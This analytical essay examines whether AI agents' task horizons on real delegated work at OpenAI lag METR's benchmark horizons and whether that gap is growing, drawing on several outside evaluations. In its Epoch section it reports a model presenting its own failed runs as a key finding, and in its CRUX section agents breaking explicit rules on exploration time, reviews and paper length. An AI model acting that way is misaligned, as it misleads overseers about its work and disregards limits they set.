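Agents at OpenAI finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone in October, according to The Rundown AI. Their 50% horizon must be close to that range, and the curve through both October results puts it at about 2.2 hours. If the usual fourfold-to-sixfold difference applies, the benchmark's 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times the OpenAI figure, about half or less of the ratio Naam reports at 80%.

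The gap changes because success falls less steeply with length at OpenAI than in METR's tests. For a success rate $p$, the ratio of the two horizons is

$$R(p) = \frac{h_b}{h_i}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta_b \,-\, 1/\beta_i}$$

where $h$ is a 50% horizon, $\beta$ is a slope, and the subscripts stand for benchmark and internal. With equal slopes, the exponent is zero and the gap is the same at every success rate. With slopes of 0.86 for METR and 0.66 for OpenAI, the exponent is about −0.35, and the ratio rises with the success rate one asks for.

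| Success rate | Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 hours | 2.2 hours | 15 |
| 80% | 6.6 hours | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 90% | 2.6 hours | 5 minutes | 32 |

We calculated these figures from OpenAI's two October bands and a benchmark curve with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours. Naam estimates 12 minutes where we estimate 16, so he gets a 33-fold gap instead of our 24-fold one. The size of the gap also depends on the success rate chosen, and it would be larger at 90%.

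We can also compare success rates instead of horizons. The benchmark curve in the table predicts that an agent will finish 89% of tasks in the middle of the two-to-four-hour band and 82% in the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band. OpenAI's agents finished 46% and 35%. The gap is still large, even with no extrapolation from OpenAI's results. On the shorter band, the agents failed about five times as often as the curve predicts.

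### The reliability gap

Naam's essay has a section called "AI's Reliability Gap". In his figures, this gap is the difference between what an agent can do half the time and what it does dependably. METR's 80% horizons are about one-fifth as long as its 50% horizons. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, eleven times the 12 minutes Naam gives at 80%.

The case for using 80% is that people rely on work only when it is usually right. METR agrees that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon. It says automation might not be worthwhile below a 98% success rate when failures have serious consequences and are hard to detect. For example, an agent that makes a mistake in the code for a long training run could waste weeks of computing before anyone notices.

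Much research doesn't require an 80% success rate, though. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's answer takes 20 minutes. If a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking, delegating saves time on average when the agent succeeds more than one time in nine. At a 46% success rate, it saves about an hour per attempt. If checking takes two hours, however, the agent has to succeed more than two times in three for delegating to save time.

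OpenAI's researchers seem to be mostly in the first situation. In the company's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. People wouldn't offer that much for a tool only good for 12-minute jobs. Their answers are compatible with Naam's number, because the same agents that succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks have a useful 50% chance of completing an afternoon's work.

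There are also technical reasons to distrust 80% horizons, including METR's. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks affect its height on short ones. The January note calls 80% horizons "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve for measuring high success rates when there are enough tasks.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two. A new version does equally well on short tasks and better on the longest. The fitted 50% horizon might rise to 12 hours, but the extra successes at the far end also flatten the curve, say from a slope of 0.86 to 0.70. Its 80% horizon then comes out at 1 hour 39 minutes, shorter than before, though the model has got worse at nothing. (The numbers are invented; METR describes the effect.)

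Our reconstruction of the internal horizon has the same problem. If OpenAI's agents were nearly perfect on 15-minute jobs, we couldn't tell from the two long bands.

Length may also not be what makes office work hard. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR says it still doesn't know why. In the figures EconoTimes reported for work at OpenAI, the kind of work made more difference than the length band, so giving an agent more suitable work could help more than giving it shorter work.

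### Tasks that nobody could complete

Some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a strange result when there is no bug, to make an idea work that can't work, or to analyse files it has no permission to open. Each impossible task counts as a failure if it stays in the data. METR repairs or removes broken tasks when it finds them, and if a person has completed a task in a timed attempt, that proves the task is possible.

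We can illustrate the effect by adding a ceiling to METR's curve. If nobody could complete a share $c$ of the tasks as given, at every length, then the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1-c}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

and the measured horizon at success rate $p$ becomes

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-c}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table applies this to an imaginary agent with a true 50% horizon of ten hours and a true 80% horizon of two.

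| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 8.8 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 5.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon is a fifth of its true length, while the 50% horizon is still two-thirds. If 20% or more are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, because it would have to succeed on every task that is possible, including the longest, just to approach 80% overall.

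The reason is that the higher target allows few failures. An agent with an 80% target can fail on 20 tasks out of 100. If 15 are impossible, it can fail on only five of the other 85, and it achieves that only on very short tasks. At a 50% target, it could still fail on 35 of the 85.

METR made a similar argument about its own tests in its January note. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. An 80% horizon is safe from that problem on a carefully checked benchmark, but much less safe when the tasks are whatever prompts researchers typed.

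If 19% of the tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon shrinks about 32-fold. Impossible tasks alone could therefore account for Naam's whole ratio of 33 for OpenAI, even if agents did as well on the remaining office tasks as in METR's tests.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks rule that out. The benchmark curve used earlier predicts 89% and 82% success on the two bands. If 19% of tasks were impossible, those predictions would fall to 72% and 66%, still far above the 46% and 35% that OpenAI reported. Impossible tasks alone could explain the reported rates only if they made up 48% of the shorter band and 57% of the longer one. It is hard to believe that so many requests from professional researchers were impossible. In monitoring work, where the success rate was 79%, at most 21% of the tasks can have been impossible.

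A moderate share of impossible tasks remains quite plausible, and we can correct for it. If 15% of the tasks in each band were impossible, agents finished 54% and 41% of the rest. A curve through those two rates has a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, which lowers the ratios to the benchmark to about 9 and 12. The correction at 80% is about twofold, compared with fivefold in the table, because our estimate comes from the middle of the curve, where the ceiling on success rates matters less. An estimate based on success rates for very short tasks would need the larger correction.

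Naam answers this objection in his addendum. His main argument also suggests a reply, though this is our reconstruction and not a summary of his answer. Real work includes confused and hopeless requests, and an AI that replaced researchers would have to deal with them. A good employee who gets such a request works out what is wrong and reports back. An agent that spends hours on a nonexistent bug, or invents one, has failed at an important part of the job.

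That reply justifies keeping impossible tasks in a measure of how agents cope with office work, but not comparing the result with METR's horizons. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible and OpenAI's classifier counts an honest "this can't be done" as a failure, the best possible human would have no 80% horizon either. Even on METR's checked tasks, skilled people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at anything longer than a minute. No one has measured how often OpenAI's own researchers would finish the delegated tasks, so we don't know how much of the 54% failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks reflects worse performance than a human's.

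### How much the uncertainties matter

Naam's second appendix asks how much the uncertainties in his estimates matter. The figures above allow a rough answer of our own for OpenAI.

Two of the errors could make the ratio either too high or too low. Changing OpenAI's two success rates by one percentage point each can put the internal 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes. The ECI-to-hours conversion is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the two errors are independent, together they make Naam's ratio of 33 uncertain by a factor of about two, for a range of 16 to 66. The ratio of 15 at 50% success has a narrower range, from about 9 to 25, because the internal horizon there is close to the data. A ratio of one would mean no gap, and both ranges are well above that, so errors of this sort can't eliminate the gap.

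The one-sided errors could weaken Naam's case more. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the ratio at 50% success would fall from 15 to about 9. If OpenAI's hours also assume someone who knows the project, and the factor is 5, the lowest METR found, the ratio falls to 2. At a factor of 18 it falls below 1, which would mean agents do better on delegated work than on METR's tests. Nothing else in OpenAI's reports suggests that, so the full correction is probably too big. But a ratio of about 5 at 50% success is as consistent with the published figures as a ratio of 15.

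Selection works against these corrections, since researchers presumably keep the work least suited to delegation for themselves. The size of this selection effect is unknown. OpenAI could measure the effect of the human times fairly easily by taking a few dozen delegated tasks from its records and timing two people on each, one from the project and one new to it.

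## Whether the gap is growing

If real work trailed the benchmarks by a fixed delay, forecasters could allow for it by making their dates later, but Naam says the gap is "growing wider every month". His evidence is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's chart predict.

### From June to October

Naam's introduction makes this claim without numbers, but his ratios imply that OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes. If that is the October value, we can calculate how short the horizon must have been in June for its growth to match each projection.

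| Projection | Doubling time | Growth in four months | June value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's updated chart | 3.6 months | 2.2-fold | 5.6 minutes |
| METR's chart extended with ECI | 4.3 months | 1.9-fold | 6.3 minutes |
| AI 2027 | 3 to 4 months | 2 to 2.5-fold | 5 to 6 minutes |

Faisal reports the first doubling time, and the second assumes five ECI points per doubling. For AI 2027, we used two points on the published line. The first is four hours at the end of 2025, which a commenter read off the graph in tdo's thread. The second is 22 hours in early autumn 2026, which Naam's ratio of 111 implies. A steeper ECI conversion, like the one needed to reach his 26.7 hours, would predict about fivefold growth in four months.

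So the internal horizon kept up with the projections in the table if it was five or six minutes in June. If Naam is right, it must have been well above that. With $H_0$ and $H_1$ for the horizons at the start and end of a period of $\Delta$ months, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\log_2(H_1/H_0)}$$

For a period of four months that ends at 12 minutes, this gives:

| Horizon in June | Doubling time |
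|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.5 months |
| 6 minutes | 4 months |
| 8 minutes | 7 months |
| 10 minutes | 15 months |
| 11 minutes | 32 months |

A four-minute difference in the June estimate is enough to change the result from growth at AI 2027's pace to near stagnation, and the estimates aren't nearly that precise. An error of one percentage point in the success rates can put the October value anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes.

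Over a longer period, the same error would hardly matter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* covers growth in task length from two seconds to 110 minutes, almost 12 doublings in six years. If one endpoint were off by a factor of 1.5, the doubling time would change by about 5%. Over four months at the recent pace METR reports, that error could make a true doubling time of 3.6 months look like 7.6 months.

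Some errors don't affect the growth rate. If OpenAI's classifier always assumes a person who knows the project, for example, every internal horizon is too short by the same factor. Similarly, ErnestScribbler found that in METR's data, corrections that changed the horizons a lot barely changed the doubling time. The main objection to the size of Naam's gap, which is about whose hours OpenAI is counting, therefore doesn't undermine his claim about growth as long as the factor stays constant. If the classifier's way of estimating time changed, that would look like a change in the agents.

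Timing could also matter, because horizons rise in steps as new models come into use. A four-month period that begins just after a good release and ends just before the next will look flat. The four months in question also include OpenAI's security restrictions in July and August, which may have held agents back for reasons unrelated to their ability.

### Growth since March

OpenAI's November figures cover seven months instead of four and look much less like stagnation. We placed the two length bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as before, and fitted METR's curve to the rates EconoTimes reported for them, which were 23% and 13% in March and 46% and 35% in October.

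| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Internal horizons grew nearly as fast as METR's benchmark horizons at 35% success, where the estimates stay closest to OpenAI's data. They grew more slowly at 50%. At 80% they hardly grew, which fits Naam's claim rather well. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months at all three success rates, the gap widened by about 7% at 35% success, by half at 50%, and threefold at 80%.

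The near-stagnation at 80% comes from a flattening of the fitted curve, whose slope fell from 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October. The agents improved on long tasks, but the flatter curve implies that most of the gain disappears on short tasks. That implication is extrapolated from tasks of several hours to tasks of a quarter of an hour, and nobody observed it directly.

We can instead give both months the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope generally predicts better on METR's tests, though nobody has shown this for delegated work. With a shared slope of 0.83, the 80% horizon rises from 7 minutes to 28, doubling every 3.5 months, and the gap doesn't grow.

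We can't tell from OpenAI's four rates which version is right. If the March rates were really 22% and 14%, and the October rates 47% and 34%, the two slopes would be almost equal and the 80% horizon would have quadrupled, from 6 minutes to 25. If we move each rate one point the other way, the horizon falls from 21 minutes to 9. Naam may be right that the gap is growing, but we can't establish that from two bands of long tasks, though we could if we also had success rates for short tasks in both months.

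Even if the 80% horizon did grow slowly on real work, the same may be true on METR's tests. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, METR's 50% horizon grew about 2.5-fold and its 80% horizon about 1.4-fold, compared with 2.6-fold and 1.3-fold for OpenAI in our table. Over the longer run, METR's two horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so this one pair of models may be a fluke. But if recent models have mostly improved on long tasks, a projection that assumes the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon is too fast for METR's tests as well.

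Slow growth at this level may also reflect worse on the agents than the doubling time suggests. On METR's tasks, horizons between two and 30 minutes are the easiest to lengthen. If delegated tasks behave the same way, OpenAI's 80% horizon should have been growing unusually fast. They may not, which would make the comparison of doubling times less reliable.

### When the tasks change

METR gives every model the same tasks, apart from occasional revisions. OpenAI's researchers choose new tasks every day, and their choices depend on what they think the agents can do. In spring, a researcher might ask an agent to add a specified option to a program. By autumn, the same researcher might ask it to find out why an experiment gave odd results. Either job might take a person three hours, so both fall in the same time band, but the second is much harder to hand over to an agent.

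The success rate on tasks of a given length can therefore stay the same while the agents get better. In an invented example, users delegate 100 tasks a month, each of which would take a person three hours.

| Type of task | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly specified | 75 tasks, 60% succeed | 50 tasks, 70% succeed |
| Vague | 25 tasks, 20% succeed | 50 tasks, 30% succeed |
| All tasks | 100 tasks, 50% succeed | 100 tasks, 50% succeed |

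The agents improved by ten percentage points on both types of task, but the average stayed the same because researchers gave them twice as many vague tasks. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Any horizon calculated from the bottom row would show no progress.

Such a shift affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If agents stayed equally able but the share of delegated tasks that nobody could complete rose from 10% to 15% as requests became more speculative, the measured 80% horizon of the imaginary agent in the earlier calculation would fall from 54 minutes to 24. That drop would cancel about four months of growth at METR's pace. The 50% horizon would fall only from 7.7 hours to 6.6. A modest change in what researchers ask for could therefore produce the pattern Naam describes, in which the 80% horizon grows slowly while success on long tasks rises rapidly.

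There is some evidence that requests did become more ambitious. OpenAI reported in September, based on internal data and staff impressions, that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length roughly removes the effect of longer tasks, but it doesn't separate higher-level tasks from routine ones of the same length.

Johnston and colleagues found that, among individual Codex users outside OpenAI, the share who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people using Codex more often would have pushed the share up even if their requests were no more ambitious. If one request in a hundred is that long, a user who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance of including one, and a user who makes a hundred has a 63% chance.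 Use was certainly growing inside OpenAI, where the median researcher generated over 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025.

### Delegating what works

Changes in delegation could also make the agents look better than they are. The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could help explain the rise in success since March. Researchers learn which tasks agents do badly and stop delegating them. They also learn to write fuller instructions and to set up tests that an agent can run on its own work. These changes help OpenAI, but they wouldn't affect the results of a test that gave the March and October models the same prompt.

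OpenAI's September report contains signs of this too. The agent work that grew notably included monitoring, which has the 79% success rate, and technical help, where staff say agents excel. If monitoring rose from 10% to 25% of the tasks in a band, and agents succeeded at 40% of everything else throughout, the average would rise from 44% to 50% with no improvement in the agents. (The shares are invented, because OpenAI's breakdown counts text and not tasks.)

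The number of interventions might have changed as well. A researcher watching one agent will correct it at the first odd step. A researcher running four or more may notice nothing until the end, by which time some of the agents will have recovered by themselves. OpenAI would then record more successes without intervention partly because people were interrupting less. Some agents would also fail when a quick correction could have saved them, but this wouldn't lower the stricter count, which already excludes tasks that needed a correction.

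The growth of monitoring and technical help makes the agents' results look better, while the move to higher-level requests makes them look worse. It's hard to say which effect is larger. The monitoring example added only six points, too few to explain the 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, so the agents themselves very probably improved. It's unclear by how much, and OpenAI's caution about changing assignments doesn't settle whether the rise overstates or understates the improvement.

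### How to separate progress from a changing mix

OpenAI could find out by saving a few hundred delegated tasks, with the original instructions and a copy of the code as it was at the time, then giving the same set to each new model and grading every attempt the same way. With 200 tasks, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise of roughly the size seen since March.

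Running the older agent on the newer tasks as well would measure how much harder the tasks had become. In the invented example, the results would be:

| | First month's tasks | Second month's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First month's agent | 50% | 40% |
| Second month's agent | 60% | 50% |

OpenAI's published rates correspond to the top left and bottom right cells, between which both the agent and the tasks change. The other two cells show that the newer agent scores ten points higher on either set of tasks, and that either agent scores ten points lower on the newer tasks. If Naam is right that agents are improving slowly, each new model would score only slightly higher than the last on the old tasks.

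In a rerun, the finished solution may be in a newer model's training data, and tasks that depended on a live training run or a conversation with a researcher are hard to restage. Researchers also chose the saved tasks with an older model in mind, so a model could improve steadily on them and still make little progress on the vaguer work people want to delegate next. OpenAI would have to add new tasks regularly and keep some of the old ones in each new set.

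Alternatively, OpenAI could publish success rates and task counts for each type of work, length band and month. Anyone could then recalculate the average success rate with the mix of tasks held constant, without new runs. In the example, applying the second month's success rates to the first month's mix gives 60%. This works only if the categories capture how the tasks changed. A label such as "research code" covers both requests with precise specifications and requests based on a hunch, so someone would also have to grade how clear each request was, preferably without knowing its month or whether the agent succeeded.

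## Other tests of AI on realistic work

Several groups outside OpenAI and Google have tested AI on fixed sets of realistic tasks, so their results aren't affected by researchers changing what they delegate to AI. Most of the results support Naam's premise that AI does worse on messy work than on tidy benchmark tasks, but they give much less support to his claim that the gap is growing.

The claim about growth matters more to forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calculates that AI would first reach a horizon of one working month 0.6 years later if every horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double.

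### Messy tasks and unfinished code

METR rates a task's messiness by giving it one point for each of 16 factors that apply, such as a novel situation or a limited resource. The longer tasks in METR's suite averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that a task like "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what a task's length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain.

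Messiness probably explains much of the shortfall at OpenAI, but not all of it. The benchmark curve used earlier predicts success rates 43 and 47 percentage points higher than OpenAI reported for its two length bands. If each point of messiness lowers success by 8 percentage points, delegated tasks would need an average messiness score of about 9 to account for the whole shortfall, or about 10 if messiness has less effect when success is near 100%. Either score seems high for everyday debugging. The calculation is ours, and it extrapolates a result from early-2025 models beyond the messiest task METR had.

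The same analysis is evidence against a growing gap. METR split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half and tracked AI progress on both from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in each half. METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, but even these were fairly tidy, and METR did not rule out much slower progress on the work that automating a software engineer's job would require.

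METR also compared automatic marking with human review. In August 2025 it had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that none of the passing code was ready to merge into the projects. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix each piece.

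Reviewing the code therefore greatly lowered the measured success rate. Eighteen tasks are too few to show by how much, because a true rate of up to about 15% could plausibly produce no successes in 18 attempts. Even at 15%, the horizon for mergeable code would be about a quarter of the horizon for code that passes tests (our calculation, with a typical METR slope of 0.86). The experiment tested only one model, now long out of date, so it can't show how fast AI is improving. Code that needs half an hour of repair can still save a developer time.

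### Developers with and without AI

METR's best-known evidence on real work is a randomised trial from July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

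The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and described the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18% *less* time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considered these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because METR might make them do those tasks without it. The tasks they held back were presumably the ones where AI helps most. METR concluded that it would have to redesign the experiment.

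Neither trial can produce a task horizon, because both measured people working with AI rather than AI working alone. The original result supports Naam's general point, since the models of early 2025 did well on coding benchmarks but still slowed experts down. However, the change among the returning developers took less than a year. Both of the new intervals include zero effect, so this change is only weak evidence of fast improvement, but it isn't evidence of slow improvement.

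### Work that needs judgment

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch then built a broader test from tasks across the organisation, including graphic design, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Agents have to find the context they need and use several tools, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to employees.

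The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading rubric. Every piece of work would still have needed to be revised or rejected if an employee had submitted it.

Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that calls for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic to match, but it put so much information in the graphic that it was unreadable.

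Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

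The two leading models have about the same ECI score, so converting ECI to hours would give them about the same horizon, but one did far better on Epoch's work. This supports the objection that ECI may be the wrong measure. It also makes it risky to infer from a model's ECI score how well it will perform at one company.

Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better human work. If OpenAI's classifier has the same bias, the true success rates are lower than the published ones and Naam's gap is larger. The risk of this bias is smaller where the classifier has firm evidence, such as a program that crashed.

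Rubric scores are hard to compare with METR's success rates because rubrics give partial credit. If a task has ten rubric items and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it gets the whole task right about 1% of the time. At 82% per item, it does so 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Real items are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model could fail nearly every task for a long while, then start passing many of them after a modest improvement in its rubric score.

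This has already happened with one task, a basic chart-making exercise that Epoch removed from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and staff now partly automate that step. Between the two rounds, the average for Anthropic's best model rose from 65% to 82%, while the average for OpenAI's did not change. Two rounds a month apart are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that the models still perform below the level of an employee.

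A project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), whose members include academics and staff of the UK AI Security Institute, went further and asked agents to do a whole piece of open-ended AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Each submission's authors then graded what the agent produced.

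This design avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. An agent can't find the answer online, because nobody has published it. And the graders have spent months on the question, so they are harder to fool than an overworked peer reviewer, but they could be unfair to a good approach that differs from their own.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a summary by members of the project, describes how the attempts went wrong. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When they got negative feedback, they added caveats to their findings and kept pursuing unpromising ideas. They also broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

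These failures would be expensive in a company. An agent stuck on a bug needs a hint, but one that pursues a poor idea for days and responds to criticism with caveats needs someone to take over the direction of the project. CRUX is therefore good evidence that agents succeed less often at open-ended research than on METR's tests. However, two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and there was no earlier round from which to calculate a rate of growth.

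### Projects that take days

Agents do better on very long tasks when they get frequent feedback. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) tested this on 134 tasks from scientific research, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Experts needed 57 hours on average, and up to 320. The researchers ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task for 12 hours.

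An agent could run its own tests as often as it liked and submit its work to a separate judge, which marked it against hidden criteria and returned scores or comments. This is far more guidance than CRUX's agents had. ByteDance found that the average score across tasks follows

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the agent has worked, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling its score approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling. The slope $\beta$ sets how suddenly the improvement comes. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, but here the horizontal axis is the agent's working time and not the time a person would need.

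The curve fitted the averages closely. When ByteDance fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it predicted scores over the rest of the run to within about one point out of 100. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. Agents also did better in one continuous run than in several fresh attempts, so they made some use of what they had learned earlier in the run.

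Among models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled about every three months. That is slightly faster than the 3.6-month doubling time in press reports of METR's latest chart, but the two rates measure different things, and an agent that learns twice as fast can't necessarily do tasks twice as long. In an example of our own, an agent with a slope of 1 that reaches half its ceiling in four hours reaches 75% of it in 12 hours. If it learned twice as fast, it would reach 86% in the same 12 hours.

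*EdgeBench* cannot show whether agents complete 57-hour tasks, because its designers chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the top score. It is evidence against slow progress on long tasks that come with good feedback. Together with CRUX, it also supports Naam's explanation for the gap, since agents kept improving when a judge told them how they were doing but got stuck when they had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

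The clearest evidence of AI completing long jobs comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had sold to clients on Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, audio and web applications, and freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

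When the test launched in October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that by July 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 16.1%. The best AI's odds of success therefore rose about 7.5-fold in roughly eight months. By our calculation, using a slope of 0.86, this corresponds to a task horizon that doubles every two and a half months, which is faster than METR's recent trend.

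Better conditions probably explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the original tests stopped the AI after an hour and gave it little suitable software. The testers had improved both the time limit and the software by the time Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 4%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026), agents in the July round had up to 24 hours of computing time and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client, and the first revised its work in response. But Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same round, so the models had improved too.

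*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Naam does, that benchmarks can overstate what AI does in practice. It adds that benchmarks can also understate it, because they usually run on small budgets and for short periods.

Reliability can also rise quickly once a model has the basic ability. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty in six months. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, so this is another case of fast progress where feedback is good.

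### How large a gap these tests imply

The tests of freelance and office work allow a rough estimate of the gap that doesn't use OpenAI's or Google's data. If people need an average of $t$ hours for a set of tasks and a model succeeds on a share $p$ of them, METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GDPval, from OpenAI, consists of tasks from 44 occupations. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The average times in the table, and all the success rates except Fable 5's, come from Brand and Burnham. We calculated the implied horizons using a slope of 0.86, then divided METR's 50% horizon for each model by the implied horizon to get the ratios.

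| Test and model | Average human time | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon | METR 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, GPT-5.2 | 7 hours | 71% | 20 hours | 5.9 hours | 0.3 |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 hours | 30% | 45 minutes | 12 hours | 16 |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 hours | 4% | 43 minutes | 12 hours | 17 |
| Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 | 29 hours | 16% | 4.3 hours | 30 hours (estimated) | 7 |

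On GDPval, by contrast, GPT-5.2 did better than METR's tests would predict. GDPval's tasks resemble office work, but each comes with full instructions and only the files it needs. The scoring is also generous, because it counts ties with a human professional as successes, so an AI exactly as good as the professional would succeed at least half the time.

The ratios of 16 and 17 are closer to Naam's 33, and to the ratio of 15 calculated earlier from OpenAI's results at 50% success. Both are uncertain because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. They may also be higher than they would be for ordinary technical work, because Mercor's professionals refined their tasks to make them harder for AI, and freelance projects need a lot of visual work, a known weakness of the models.

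The ratio on freelance projects fell from 17 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Fable 5. The 30 hours for Fable 5 is five times the lowest of the earlier ECI-based estimates of its 80% horizon. If each doubling of the horizon takes three ECI points instead of five, the ratio for Fable 5 is 14, so the gap still narrows. The gap widens, with a ratio of about 29, only under the steep conversion that gives a horizon close to Naam's 26.7 hours.

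These tests therefore support a gap of around ten or twenty times on some kinds of work and no gap on others. A ratio of 33 at 80% success is plausible given that evidence, especially if success rates fall less steeply with task length on real work than on METR's tasks. None of the tests supports a ratio in the hundreds between the same model's performance on a benchmark and on real work.

The outside evidence on AI's rate of improvement mostly goes against Naam. In tests that followed progress over a year or so, AI either improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, or improved faster on freelance work than METR's chart shows. But nobody has yet repeated a test like CRUX's on successive generations of models, and a widening gap would weaken the forecasts most if it were in open-ended research.

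## How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The internal horizons Naam uses come from OpenAI and Google, but the forecasts he disputes rely most on evidence from Anthropic. If Anthropic's AI is far better at research than its rivals', we can learn little about Anthropic from OpenAI's short horizon.

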